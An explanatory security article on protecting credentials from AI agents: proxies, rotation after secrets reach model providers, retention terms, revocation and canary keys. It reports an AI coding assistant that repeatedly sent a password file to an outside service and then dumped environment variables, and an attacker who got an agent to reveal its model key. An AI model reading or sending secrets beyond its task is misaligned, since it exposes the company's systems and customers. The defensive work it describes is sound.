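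Hiding the key limits when and where misuse can happen. The agent can misuse a hidden key only while it has access to the proxy, which can record every request, and the company can end the misuse by stopping the agent. Someone who has copied the key can keep misusing it after the company stops the agent, possibly on a computer the company can't see.

Per-action rules make the proxy check what a request does as well as where it goes. Rules for the billing service might look like this:

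```
GET   /invoices/*   allow
POST  /reminders    ask a person
anything else       refuse
```

The DELETE request now fails, even if the key permits it. The last rule matters most because it covers actions that the company didn't think of. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy of this kind for Git. The agent logs in to the proxy with a limited credential, and the proxy checks, for instance, that the agent is pushing code only to the branch set for the task before adding the real GitHub token. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises users to allow only the domains and request types that the task needs.

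Allowing a read-only agent to send only GET requests comes close to enforcing what the company meant by read-only, but some services change data in response to a GET request. Others use POST for both reading and writing, so the proxy has to interpret the body of each POST request to tell reads from writes.

Someone has to write these rules for every service and update them when the service changes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that users give agents tasks in ordinary language and change them along the way. A fixed rule may be too strict for one task and too loose for the next, and the paper describes translating tasks into rules reliably as an open research problem. A harmful action can also comply with the rules. Anthropic's proxy can confirm that code is going to the right branch, but not that the code is harmless.

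A person can make some of these judgements. Apache Magpie requires explicit approval before its agents do anything that other people will see, such as pushing code or opening a pull request. But people get tired of approving things, and Ganesan acknowledges that nobody has yet studied whether they would read the Agent Authenticator's prompts carefully. If an approver accepts one in 20 harmful requests, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has about a 51% chance of getting at least one approved.

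Requiring approval also limits how independently an agent can work. Jha and colleagues distinguish agents whose users approve individual commands from more autonomous ones whose users see only the finished result, such as a deployed application. With the more autonomous agents, a harmful request may reach a shared system before anyone looks at it.

Rules can reduce the number of requests that people have to review. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a day through a proxy. At 15 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 50 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If the rules allow 190 routine reads and refuse six other requests, a person has to decide on only four and can spend several minutes on each. An agent that works overnight would have to wait until morning for those four decisions.

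## Whether sending a secret to a model provider calls for rotation

A company that finds a production password in an agent's transcript has to decide whether to rotate (replace) it. Unless the model runs on the company's own machines, the password has also gone to a model provider. On the strict view, disclosure to anyone but the intended holders is a compromise, so the company should rotate the password. The opposing view is that a model provider is a contracted cloud service like any other, so the company needs to rotate only if there is evidence that the password spread beyond the provider.

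### A password file sent ten times

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* described a case that the security company NordLayer uncovered. An engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords, a token for a human resources system, and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the file's contents to an outside AI service.

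When the assistant later worked in a fresh copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised the engineer to rotate the credentials.

TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*, which describes the case, doesn't name the AI service or report any misuse of the credentials. NordLayer observed the case with a monitoring tool it sells, so it has a commercial interest in such cases.

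Rotation alone would not have solved the problem. If the engineer had replaced the passwords after the first session and saved the new ones in the same file, the second session would have sent those too. The company first had to stop the assistant from reading the file, for instance by using a credential proxy for the GitLab token. Otherwise, under the strict view, it would have had to rotate the credentials ten times in three weeks.

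### What counts as a compromise

NIST's glossary entry for *compromise* gives nine definitions from US government documents. The one from NIST's main key-management guidance includes the "unauthorized disclosure" of sensitive key information. It lists unauthorised use separately, so a disclosure can be a compromise even if nobody uses the key.

The definitions differ in how much evidence they require. One requires a judgment that a disclosure has occurred, "based on the preponderance of the evidence", while another covers a disclosure that "may have occurred". According to NIST's *Compromised state*, suspicion is enough to put a key into the compromised state under the key-management guidance.

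The strict view therefore applies only if the provider was not authorised to receive the password, but it doesn't require proof that a thief has it. The definitions don't settle who is authorised. A company that has a contract with the provider can argue that it authorised the provider to receive whatever the company's agents send. This argument is convincing for source code, which the company meant to send, but less so for a password that an agent picked up by accident. It fails if an employee used a personal account that the company had not approved.

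18F, a US government software team, advised making secrets available only to the people and services that need them. A model provider doesn't need a database password to review code, so by this standard it shouldn't have the password, even if it is trustworthy.

Code hosts and security companies mostly favour the strict view for secrets in repositories:

- GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users to revoke or rotate an exposed secret as the first step. An older version for GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves, told users to consider sensitive data in any pushed commit compromised.
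- *Guidance for removing sensitive data from GitHub*, written for engineering teams, applies the same rule to private and internal repositories.
- GitGuardian advises developers to assume that a secret leaked in a public repository is "compromised forever".
- NHI Management Group recommends treating every exposed secret as compromised until proven otherwise.

This advice doesn't fully apply to model providers. Hundreds of colleagues may be able to copy a private repository, and its history is kept indefinitely, while a provider's log may be open to only a few employees and last a month. However, a company can search its own repositories for copies of the secret but, as Sonar points out, not a provider's logs.

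OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks secret leakage second among its 2025 risks for the accounts and keys that programs use. Security Careers Help summarises the risk as secrets ending up in "unsanctioned data stores". It is unclear whether a model provider counts as one, because a company may have approved the provider for some data but not for passwords.

The contracted-service view draws on providers' commitments to businesses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes Anthropic as the data processor for its API, which means Anthropic handles data on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that qualifying organisations can configure how long OpenAI keeps their data. Many companies already trust cloud providers with their databases and even their vaults, so they might reasonably ask why a model provider is different.

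A vault is built for secrets, so it can restrict access to each one and record who reads it. In a prompt log, a password is ordinary text in a long conversation, and the customer usually can't find out who has read it. The providers' commitments on data handling are relevant to the risk, but they don't establish whether a customer can safely keep using the password.

### Where copies may remain

A reviewer should first confirm that the secret left the computer. Goldberg's *From .env to Leakage* describes a developer who found that Claude Code had loaded a proxy setting from a project's .env file. This shows that the program had the setting in memory, but not that the model received it. The transcript is better evidence because it records what entered the model's context.

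The transcript may not show everything an agent sends. Sonar reports that a researcher found xAI's coding agent Grok Build uploading entire repositories to cloud storage, including a planted API key and database password. A company that checked only the text of its prompts could miss such an upload, and the provider's terms for prompts may not cover it.

If the secret did reach the model, copies may remain in several places:

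- **The local transcript.** Anthropic's *Data usage*, in a copy from May 2026, explains that Claude Code saves transcripts as plain text on the user's computer for 30 days by default. The user can change this period.
- **The company's own archive.** Anthropic also offers a Compliance API, which gives organisations access to records of their employees' activity. The transcripts of local Claude Code sessions available through it last six years by default, unless the organisation has set a shorter period.
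- **A gateway or router.** Some companies send all their model requests through an intermediate program that selects a model or tracks costs. Sonar warns that these gateways often log prompts in plain text. Whoever operates the gateway decides how long to keep them.
- **Monitoring and search systems.** Cato Networks adds tools that record every step an agent takes, and databases that make earlier material searchable.
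- **The provider's systems.** These may include ordinary logs, material held for safety review, and training data.
- **Shared and exported conversations.** A link, a screenshot or a bug report can give the secret to people who have no contract with the company. So can a transcript that a developer commits to GitHub.

### Current retention and training terms

The table lists the usual retention periods and the date of each set of terms. The consumer terms come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the business terms from its *How long do you store my organization's data?*

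| Service | How long the provider normally keeps a prompt | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, training allowed | Up to five years in training systems, without identifying details | July 2026 |
| Claude Code on those plans, training not allowed | 30 days | May 2026 |
| Anthropic API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Claude for Work, saved chats | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | June 2026 |
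| Anthropic, zero data retention | Not stored after the reply | September 2026 |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | July 2026 |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | Left out of those logs, with exceptions | July 2026 |

OpenAI may keep its API logs longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. It grants zero retention only to customers it has approved. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current wording of the 30-day clause to 18 July 2026.

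Anthropic may also keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, even for customers with zero retention. An agent working on security problems could plausibly trigger such a flag while its context contains passwords.

Feedback can also extend retention. If a Claude Code user sends a report with the feedback command, Anthropic keeps the transcript for five years. If the user agrees to share the session after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Before uploading a session shared this way, Claude Code removes keys in known formats but leaves other file contents unchanged, so it would probably upload an ordinary password.

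Anthropic trains on consumer conversations only if the user allows it in their settings. If the user later turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using their conversations for future training, but the data stay in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' prompts or code unless the customer chooses to provide them for training.

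Zero retention has to cover the product and feature that the agent uses. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, and it doesn't cover consumer plans, third-party integrations or some features that need storage, such as Anthropic's hosted code execution. The API still lets a customer with zero retention use such features. Zero retention also doesn't remove local transcripts or gateway logs, which aren't on the provider's servers.

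The terms for Anthropic's most capable models are less clear. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30-day data retention for these models from 9 June 2026, on every platform that offers them. According to the company JetStream Security, Anthropic says only a limited group of approved reviewers can see flagged data, they can't export it, and a permanent record shows who accessed it.

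CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported around the start of September that Anthropic had reversed the policy. But a copy of Anthropic's API page from 9 September still listed the requirement for both models. A company that relies on zero retention should therefore get written confirmation that it applies to the exact model it uses.

### Evidence of harm

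Code models can leak secrets from their training data. In 2023, researchers got GitHub Copilot to produce thousands of strings that looked like credentials. Only a small share matched real strings on GitHub, but two of the credentials worked. Copilot's models have changed since then, and those secrets came from public code, which anyone could have searched.

A password in a private prompt is harder to extract this way. It reaches the training data only if the account's terms allow training, and models are less likely to memorise a string that appears once in that data than one that appears many times. In the NordLayer case, the assistant sent the same file ten times, which could make memorisation more likely if the service trained on the sessions. Removing identifying details from training data may not remove a password, because passwords don't usually identify anyone.

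Exposed logs are a more direct risk. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the AI company DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries open to the internet, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. A model provider's logs can therefore become public by mistake, though this incident doesn't show that anyone used the keys.

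Users can also publish secrets themselves. In mid-2025, some ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results because users had selected an option to make them discoverable when sharing them. OpenAI then removed the option.

Rehme, Piontek and Marx, in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, argue that the most severe weaknesses in companies' AI assistants are often in the surrounding infrastructure. Codenotary gives the example of an unnamed social platform for AI agents, where a configuration error let attackers read private messages and authentication tokens. The same kind of error in a gateway could expose prompts. A small company's gateway may also have fewer security staff than a large provider, so a reviewer should check the gateway as well as the provider's terms.

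None of these cases is a confirmed theft of customers' credentials from a major provider's prompt logs, so they can't be used to estimate how often such thefts happen. Even having no known thefts would be weak evidence of safety, because a company whose password is misused often can't tell which copy was stolen.

### When rotation is worth its cost

Suppose p is the chance that someone misuses a disclosed copy before the credential stops working, H is the cost of that misuse, and C is the cost of rotation, including any outage it causes. Rotation is worthwhile if:

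```
p × H > C,  or  p > C / H
```

If misuse of a production password would cost £1 million and rotating it would cost £1,000, rotation is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is more than one in 1,000. The evidence above is too limited to show that the chance is lower, so a company that leaves the password in place is relying on an estimate nobody can check.

The effort of rotating a secret varies widely. The University of Illinois' *Secret Management Resources for Software Developers* (2026) recommends automated rotation, partly because it can prevent outages. It notes that after campus secrets were compromised, the happiest staff were those who could replace them immediately with a reliable and well-tested process. By contrast, Infisical points out that a team may have to check six systems to find out where a secret is used. Automation makes rotation so easy that the dispute about definitions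 hardly matters.

Delaying rotation also reduces its benefit. Sonar cites Verizon's 2025 finding that the median time to fix a leaked secret in a public repository was 94 days. If a company took that long to rotate a password it had sent to a provider that keeps logs for 30 days, the provider would normally have deleted its copy about two months earlier. Rotation would then protect only against copies that were stored elsewhere or that someone had already taken.

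A reviewer can decide as follows:

1. **Stop further disclosure.** Find out which values the agent sent, including others in the same file, and prevent the next session from sending them again.
2. **Establish who could see each value.** If it reached a public page, an unapproved service or people who shouldn't have it, revoke it immediately unless it is demonstrably harmless. If only an approved provider received it, continue.
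3. **Work out its reach.** Use the effective-authority procedure.
4. **Check its remaining life.** Compare this with the time needed to revoke it, and look for a refresh token or another credential that could extend access.
5. **Compare the cost of rotation with the possible harm.** If rotation is cheap, do it. If it is expensive and the credential is powerful, set a date within days and restrict where the credential works until then.

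The table applies this to three credentials that an agent sent to an approved provider under standard 30-day terms, with no sign that they went anywhere else.

| | Test key | Production database password | Token that expires in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A test service with invented data and no spending | All customer records | One project's files |
| Remaining life | Until someone revokes it | Until someone changes it | At most one hour |
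| Cost of rotation | A few minutes | Several hours and a possible outage | Small, if the service supports revocation |
| Decision | Replace it at the next convenient time | Rotate it promptly | Let it expire |

Whether to rotate the test key depends on what the test service contains. Developers sometimes copy real customer data into a test database, and a key for a test account may let someone run up a bill. In either case, the company should treat the key like a production credential.

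The production password calls for rotation even if the company accepts the contracted-service view, because the password may stay valid for years and the provider doesn't control copies in the local transcript or a gateway log. If the database accepts connections only from the company's network, the company can wait a few days for planned maintenance instead of risking an outage during the working day.

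The one-hour token will usually expire before the company decides whether to rotate it. But an hour is long enough for a fast attacker to use it, so if the token could create new users or keys, the company should revoke it immediately and check whether anyone has used it. It should do the same with any refresh token the agent sent with it.

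## Revoking a credential and checking what it was used for

Revoking a credential makes every copy of it useless, including copies in transcripts, backups and gateway logs that nobody has found. It doesn't undo what anyone has already done with it, so a company that rotates an exposed credential must also check whether anyone used it to create another way in.

### Why deleting the text doesn't help

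A service still accepts a key after a developer deletes it from a settings file and commits the change, and an agent can recover the key from Git's history, as one did in GitGuardian's experiment. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022), which collects advice from practitioners, recommends revoking the secret first. Cleaning the history can wait, and it doesn't affect copies of the repository that other people already have.

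Deleting a key from a web page has the same weakness, because cached and archived copies of the page may still contain it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched recorded page loads from about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. For this reason, they consider an exposure only partly fixed if the owner removes the credential without revoking it.

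### The procedure

Suppose an agent has quoted the billing service's API key in a chat channel. The company can replace the key as follows:

1. Identify the key, its owner and its scope. The key's name or first few characters are usually enough to find it in the service's settings, so nobody has to paste the whole key into a ticket.
2. Save the logs of sign-ins, requests and changed settings in a place that the key gives no access to. Services delete logs after a while, and the company's own response will add entries that make an intruder's harder to pick out.
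3. Find every program that uses the key. The saved logs help, but a script that runs once a month may appear only in a log that covers a whole month.
4. Issue a replacement with the narrowest scope that works, store it where the agent can't read it, and switch each program to it.
5. Revoke the old key, along with any sessions and tokens that someone obtained with it.
6. Confirm that the old key fails.
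7. Search for anything that someone created or changed with the old key since the day of the exposure. GitGuardian's article in Help Net Security lists new keys, accounts and role assignments as the usual footholds.

The company should look up the credential's scope in the service's settings, because owners can be wrong about it. Demir and colleagues found a GitHub credential belonging to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which many makers of drones and toys use. The developer first told them that it could only read public repositories, then checked and found it gave full access.

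To confirm that the old key fails, someone can repeat a harmless request that worked before the revocation:

```
GET /invoices/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example
Authorization: Bearer k7Qz93hTmW

HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="invalid_token"
```

If the request didn't work before the key was revoked, its failure now may have another cause, such as a mistyped address. An "insufficient_scope" error would mean the service still accepts the key. Some services keep accepting tokens issued before the revocation until those tokens expire, so the search for changes should continue at least until then.

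### When to revoke first and accept an outage

Finding every program that uses a key can take days, and the old key works the whole time. That delay may be acceptable if only an approved model provider received the key. If the key is public, or the logs contain a use that nobody can explain, the company should revoke the key as soon as someone identifies it, then repair whatever stops working.

Advice differs on whether saving the logs should also wait in an emergency. After the compromise of ConnectWise's backup service in October 2026, Microsoft told affected organisations to preserve their logs before making changes, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026). ConnectWise told customers to save records promptly while taking any urgent containment action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's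 *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*. ConnectWise's advice is safer if an intruder may still be active, because revoking a key rarely deletes the record of its use, and exporting the logs first gives the intruder more time.

Several experiments have measured how soon strangers try a key that becomes public. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that the security company Cybenari leaked access tokens and saw the first use after 127 seconds on GitHub, 119 on PyPI and less than 60 on npm. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put live AWS keys in 75 repositories and made each one public for between one minute and 12 hours. The repositories went unnoticed for about six minutes.

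Rotating keys on a schedule does little against such speed. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes how the security company Clutch left AWS keys on code hosts, package registries and developer forums. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, attackers compromised keys at the same rate even when Clutch rotated them every hour and leaked the new ones. This is a vendor's claim, and it doesn't show that rotation is useless when the new key stays secret. A company that saves a new password in the same file its agent keeps reading exposes it much as Clutch did.

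These times apply to places that automated scanners check constantly. A key in a private transcript may go unused for months or forever, but a company can't rely on that once strangers have the transcript.

### How long exposed secrets keep working

Owners usually take far longer to revoke a secret than strangers take to find it. Of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2022, nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and over 64 per cent still worked a year later. So only about one in 12 of those still working in January 2025 stopped working during the year. At that pace, half of the remainder would still work almost eight years later.

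In an independent study by Demir and colleagues, the working credentials had been on public web pages for an average of 12 months, and some for the full five years that the researchers could check. This isn't the average time from a leak to its revocation, because the sample leaves out keys that owners revoked before September 2025, which makes the average look longer. It also leaves out any exposure after that date, which makes the average look shorter.

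The researchers then emailed the owners, asked them to remove or revoke the credentials, and checked what happened.

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials still on web pages | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Two weeks after the warning, half of the credentials were gone from the pages, but only about a quarter had stopped working. More than half still worked after almost six months. The rows start from different totals, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks. Demir and colleagues think the first row rises later because owners accidentally published credentials again, which can happen when the fault is in the program that builds the website.

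Revocation rates varied greatly between services. Owners revoked 55 per cent of the AWS credentials within two weeks, but only one Telegram credential and one Bitly credential. The researchers suggest that some owners thought removing the key was enough, some considered it harmless, and some used it in so many places that revoking it would have taken a lot of work. Many hadn't known their credentials were exposed, including 39 of the 53 people who acknowledged the warning.

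An older study found even less revocation. *Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (2023) retested secrets from 36,425 mini-apps, small programs that run inside the messaging app WeChat, and found that 99.6 per cent still worked. That figure may be too high, because the study's closer check of 100 mini-apps found only 90 still vulnerable.

### Automatic revocation and its gaps

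Code hosts and cloud providers can respond to a leaked key before its owner does. Services in GitHub's partner programme register the formats of their keys, and GitHub scans every public commit for them. When it finds a match, it notifies the service, which can revoke the key. Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab or Bitbucket. GitLab's scanning was off by default, with some features only in paid versions, and Bitbucket had none for its cloud repositories. Differences between the developers who use each site could also explain some of the gap.

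The scheme doesn't cover most of what a company's agent reads. A scan of public commits can't find a key in a private repository, a ticket, a mailbox or a saved transcript. It also can't recognise an ordinary database password, which has no registered format. Often no outside service could revoke such a password either.

Demir and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable publicly exposed keys, notify their owners, or both. Yet the researchers found 73 working Azure credentials on public web pages, some belonging to a national energy provider and a platform for school safety records. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a key is safe just because the provider hasn't sent a notice.

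Even when automatic revocation works, the owner still has to replace the key, save the logs and search for anything someone created with the key in the minutes before the service revoked it.

### Three weeks with METR's model key

The theft of a model key from METR shows how heavy misuse can go unnoticed. According to METR (2026), a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026, behind a control page that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had built the page largely with AI, and a fault silently turned off the login check, so the page was open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents.

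After getting an agent to reveal its model key, the attacker added an SSH key to the server for later access. If METR had replaced only the model key and saved the new one on the same server, the attacker could have logged in and copied it.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing three weeks of use worth about $600,000 in credits. It often runs large evaluations, so heavy use and strange errors seemed normal. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding rate limits. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to question, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key at the time.

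The misuse averaged about $1,200 an hour. If METR had discovered it and then spent eight hours working out which experiments depended on the key before revoking it, the attacker could have used almost $10,000 more in credits. The experiments would have to be very valuable to justify that delay.

After tracing the key's use to the server, METR immediately revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk, and rotated every credential on it. It also copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it, so evidence from both machines survived. METR and an outside consultant then looked for further access and found no compromise beyond the one key.

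METR has since added spending alerts to keys where possible and started monitoring for unusual use. These measures also suit a company whose agents have their own model keys, because spending on a key that one agent uses for one job is fairly predictable.

### ConnectWise and access that survives revocation

ConnectWise sells software to the outside firms that manage smaller companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' Microsoft 365 mail and files. To allow this, an administrator at each customer approves the service as an application with broad permissions. According to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026), one credential worked at every customer that had approved the application. Attackers obtained that credential in October 2026 and gained all of those permissions.

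A similar service was attacked before Cloud Backup. In May 2025, CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* warned that attackers may have obtained secrets from another company's Microsoft 365 backup service, giving them access to its customers' environments.

On 17 October, ConnectWise disabled seven application identities, revoked their certificates and invalidated the shared credentials. By then, a ConnectWise application had gained the top administrator role in one customer's environment and planted new credentials on two other applications in about five minutes. One of these belonged to Huntress, the security company monitoring the customer. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that the new credentials would have lasted until 2028, and that Huntress removed the one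 it found.

Disabling ConnectWise's applications had no effect on those credentials, because they belonged to different applications. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* quotes the company's warning that the shutdown "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant" (one customer's Microsoft environment). ConnectWise couldn't search for such changes because it can't see into its customers' environments, so each customer, or the firm managing its computers, had to do the search.

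Huntress advised them to check every application, including ones unrelated to ConnectWise, for credentials added since 13 October, and to review the sign-in log for applications, which is separate from the log Microsoft shows by default. ConnectWise also recommends checking administrator roles, permissions granted to applications, and mail-forwarding rules. ITPro and iTnews both report that Huntress advised disabling the affected applications but not deleting them.

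A search that finds no sign of access can't rule out that someone read the data. Huntress examined one environment in detail and found no sign of access to mail or files, but cautioned that Microsoft doesn't record some kinds of reading by applications. If the affected mailboxes contained passwords, their owners should change those passwords anyway.

The search can take time even for a company that turns out to be unaffected. Burke (2026), in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*, describes a New York firm that had used the backup product on only a couple of projects and still needed several hours to confirm that its customers were safe. An up-to-date list of connected applications would shorten this work.

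Narrow permissions can sometimes stop an intruder from adding new credentials to keep access after the stolen ones are revoked. The group that Microsoft calls Storm-2949 tried to add credentials to an application so that it could return after losing the stolen accounts. Microsoft reports that the attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions.

Revoking first left customers unable to make or restore backups while the service was off. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* dates the start of restoration to 28 October, eleven days after the shutdown. Existing backups remained intact, but customers had a gap between their last backup before the shutdown and their first one after it. The article suggests practising beforehand by disconnecting a supplier on purpose and then testing whether old tokens, newly added credentials and administrator roles still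 work. The same drill would suit an agent connected to several services.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake key, like the ones in Amazon's decoy, that raises an alarm when someone uses it. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) uses the broader term "honey token", which also covers decoys such as fake database records. A common type is an AWS key that Amazon recognises but that gives no useful access, so an attempt to use it appears in a log and alerts the security team.

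Grafana Labs, a software company, says the main sign that an attacker was inside its systems came from a canary, an AWS key planted to trigger an alert if anyone used it. The alert arrived as soon as the attacker checked whether the key worked, and staff contained the intrusion within minutes.

To cover what an agent can read, a company can put canaries in places such as:

- an unused profile in the cloud credentials file
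- an old settings file in each repository
- a closed ticket or an old email
- the agent's memory folder or saved transcripts
- the environment variables of a build job, for which the newsletter tl;dr sec mentions a free tool from the security company Tracebit

Rapid7 (2016) advises creating a separate canary key for each location, so that an alarm shows where the key was copied from. The company should keep the agent from reading the list of locations. It should also avoid placing a canary where a task seems to call for a key, because the agent may try it in good faith.

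An alarm means that some person or program has the canary's value and has tried it. It doesn't prove that the agent was responsible, because an infostealer or a curious employee could have read the same file. The company's own scanner can also set off the alarm if it tests the keys it finds. A researcher writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted canary keys on GitHub and received so many alerts that they had to turn the alerts off. Almost all the attempts turned out to come from one company. Canaries are therefore more informative in private places. If a canary in a private place raises an alarm with no innocent explanation, the company should assume that someone has also copied the real secrets beside it, and revoke those first.

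The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because a canary detects use, not reading. In GitGuardian's experiment, the agent found eight of nine planted credentials and used none. If all nine had been canaries, no alarm would have gone off, even though eight values were in the agent's context. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes an experiment with decoy storage folders placed online. Visitors frequently downloaded files and misused the folders in other ways, but followed the planted instructions for logging in to a server in only eight cases. An intruder may also wait, use a different key, or recognise the canary as a fake.

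Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has copied its agent's files, and that such a person would try the canary half the time. After a month without an alarm, the chance that someone has copied them is:

```
(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%
```

The absence of canary alerts has roughly halved the company's estimate. It would lower the estimate less if thieves were more cautious, and not at all if the alarm were broken, so someone should deliberately set off each canary from time to time to check that it still works.
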